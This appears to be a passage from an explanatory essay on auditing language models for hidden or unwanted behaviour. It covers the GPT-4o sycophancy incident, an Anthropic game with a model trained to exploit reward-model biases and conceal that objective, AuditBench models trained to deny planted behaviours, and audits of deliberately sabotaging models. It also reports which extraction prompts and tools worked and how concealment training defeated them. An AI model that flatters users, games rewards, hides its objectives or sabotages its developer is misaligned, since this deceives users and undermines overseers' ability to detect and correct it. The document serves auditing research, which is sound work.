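We can only infer whether inspecting the reward would have caught the problem. Someone with access could have written pairs of frank and flattering answers and compared their scores under the old and new rewards, even before training, when the weights were easy to change. OpenAI says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the thumbs signal would probably have shown this preference. An automated search like the one by Wang and colleagues might have found it even if no one suspected sycophancy.

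But inspecting the reward might well have failed. Staff who had no sycophancy test for the finished model might not have thought to run one on the reward. The effect also depended on the combination of changes, and OpenAI says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, which a test on single answers could miss. I think a simple test of the policy, with users who describe bad plans or wrong beliefs, would have been more reliable. Inspecting the reward would have helped more in finding the cause.

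Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought including thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, to block launches over behaviour problems if needed, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. None of the measures it announced would let outsiders examine the reward signals.

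Everything known about the cause comes from OpenAI, which released no comparison of versions with and without the thumbs signal. Its two accounts are unusually frank, since they describe a decision the company got wrong. Companies probably never publish such accounts of many smaller failures.

### A model with a hidden objective

Audit exercises avoid one of these problems because the organisers know what the auditors should find. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated it without knowing what was wrong.

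Sheshadri and colleagues, who replicated the model, describe three stages of training. The model first learned from invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as favoring film recommendations. It was then trained to act on most of these biases, and finally to resist attempts to make it reveal its objective. When asked to explain photosynthesis, the replicated model gives an efficiency of "3.5% (or roughly 1:28 odds)" and ends by recommending documentaries. Each habit looks harmless, and the auditor must find what connects them.

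Three of the four teams found the objective. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches through the data. The fourth team could only query the model through an interface, and it failed. Because only one team had such limited access, its failure could reflect its skill or luck as well as its access.

Two of the unusual prompts could get the model to reveal its objective. In one, the model writes the user's next message instead of its own answer, and 1.2% of these messages revealed something about the biases. In the other, the model continues a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, which worked 11.4% of the time. On average, an auditor would need about 80 samples to get one revealing response with the first method and about nine with the second.

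Both methods failed on the replicated model, a version of Llama 3.3 70B, once it had been trained to conceal its objective. Sheshadri and colleagues found an autoencoder feature that was active when the model acted on different biases, such as quoting a country's population or urging the user to vote. But the feature also responds to chemistry and other technical text, and no audit team tested whether it would have led them to the objective.

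For the replication, the researchers used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. A language model counted how many of the biases each answer exploited, and the answers with the highest counts became the chosen answers. An auditor with access to that scoring system could have found most of the problem by reading it, including the concealment, because one of the listed biases gives very low scores to answers that admit flaws from RLHF training.

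Even then, the auditor would have missed the five biases that the researchers left out of the DPO data. DPO still made the model exploit them more, because the model had read about them in the first stage. A reward model can therefore show what training encouraged without showing everything the policy learned from that training. Auditors who can't see the reward may get some of the same information from the training data, but the data in this exercise was unusually helpful because it included documents listing the reward model's flaws, which real reward models don't come with.

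### Audits by AI agents

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that investigated the original model with chat, interpretability tools and a search of the training data. A single agent found the objective 13% of the time, and it often failed because it stuck with an early theory. Pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised the rate to 42%. Success depended mainly on interpretability and the data search. Anthropic had developed the agent on the same game, though, so it may do worse elsewhere.

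*Introspection Adapters* (2026) presents a newer method that adds a small set of trained weights to make a model describe what it has learned. With these weights, the replicated model described 16 of the 52 behaviours, but never the objective behind them. Those 16 would still be enough for a developer to start looking for a common cause.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on a much wider range of models. They trained each model, a copy of Llama 3.3 70B, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with mistaken users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They made four models for each behaviour, teaching it through either example conversations or invented documents and using one of two methods to make the model deny it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation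 succeeded if the agent identified the behaviour in up to ten guesses.

| Tools, in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a second model writing the prompts | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the answer, with a second model writing the prompts | 51.6% |
| Altering the model's internal state to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

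The best tools needed no access to the model's weights. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that interpretability was key, but the two studies used different target models, tools and agents. In the original game, the researchers had trained their autoencoder on the invented documents, while *AuditBench* used a general one. Altering the models' internal state to make them more honest made the audits less successful, because the models often reported faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads.

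How a model had acquired its behaviour mattered as much as the tool. Averaged across tools, agents found 51.3% of the behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents. They found 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained against its own past admissions. In that group, no tool raised success by more than about two points over plain chat. Nobody knows which group a commercial chatbot would resemble. All the behaviours were also planted and fairly narrow, unlike the sycophancy in Olmo 3, which came from small differences spread over the whole dataset.

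*How to train your model organism* (2026) planted biases in models that answer medical questions and found that auditors without access to the weights did best when the model's written reasoning openly mentioned the bias, with a correlation of 0.79. Such audits may therefore work worst on a model whose reasoning leaves out what drives its answers.

Some exercises now test the methods that companies use before a release. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which a person working with an auditing agent examined five models, three of them trained to sabotage Anthropic. The audit identified all three and flagged neither of the harmless ones. The harmless models matter because an auditor who flagged every model would also catch every saboteur. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right only once in 32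 attempts on average, so the result is unlikely to be luck. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing, so they were much easier to catch than the model with the hidden objective.
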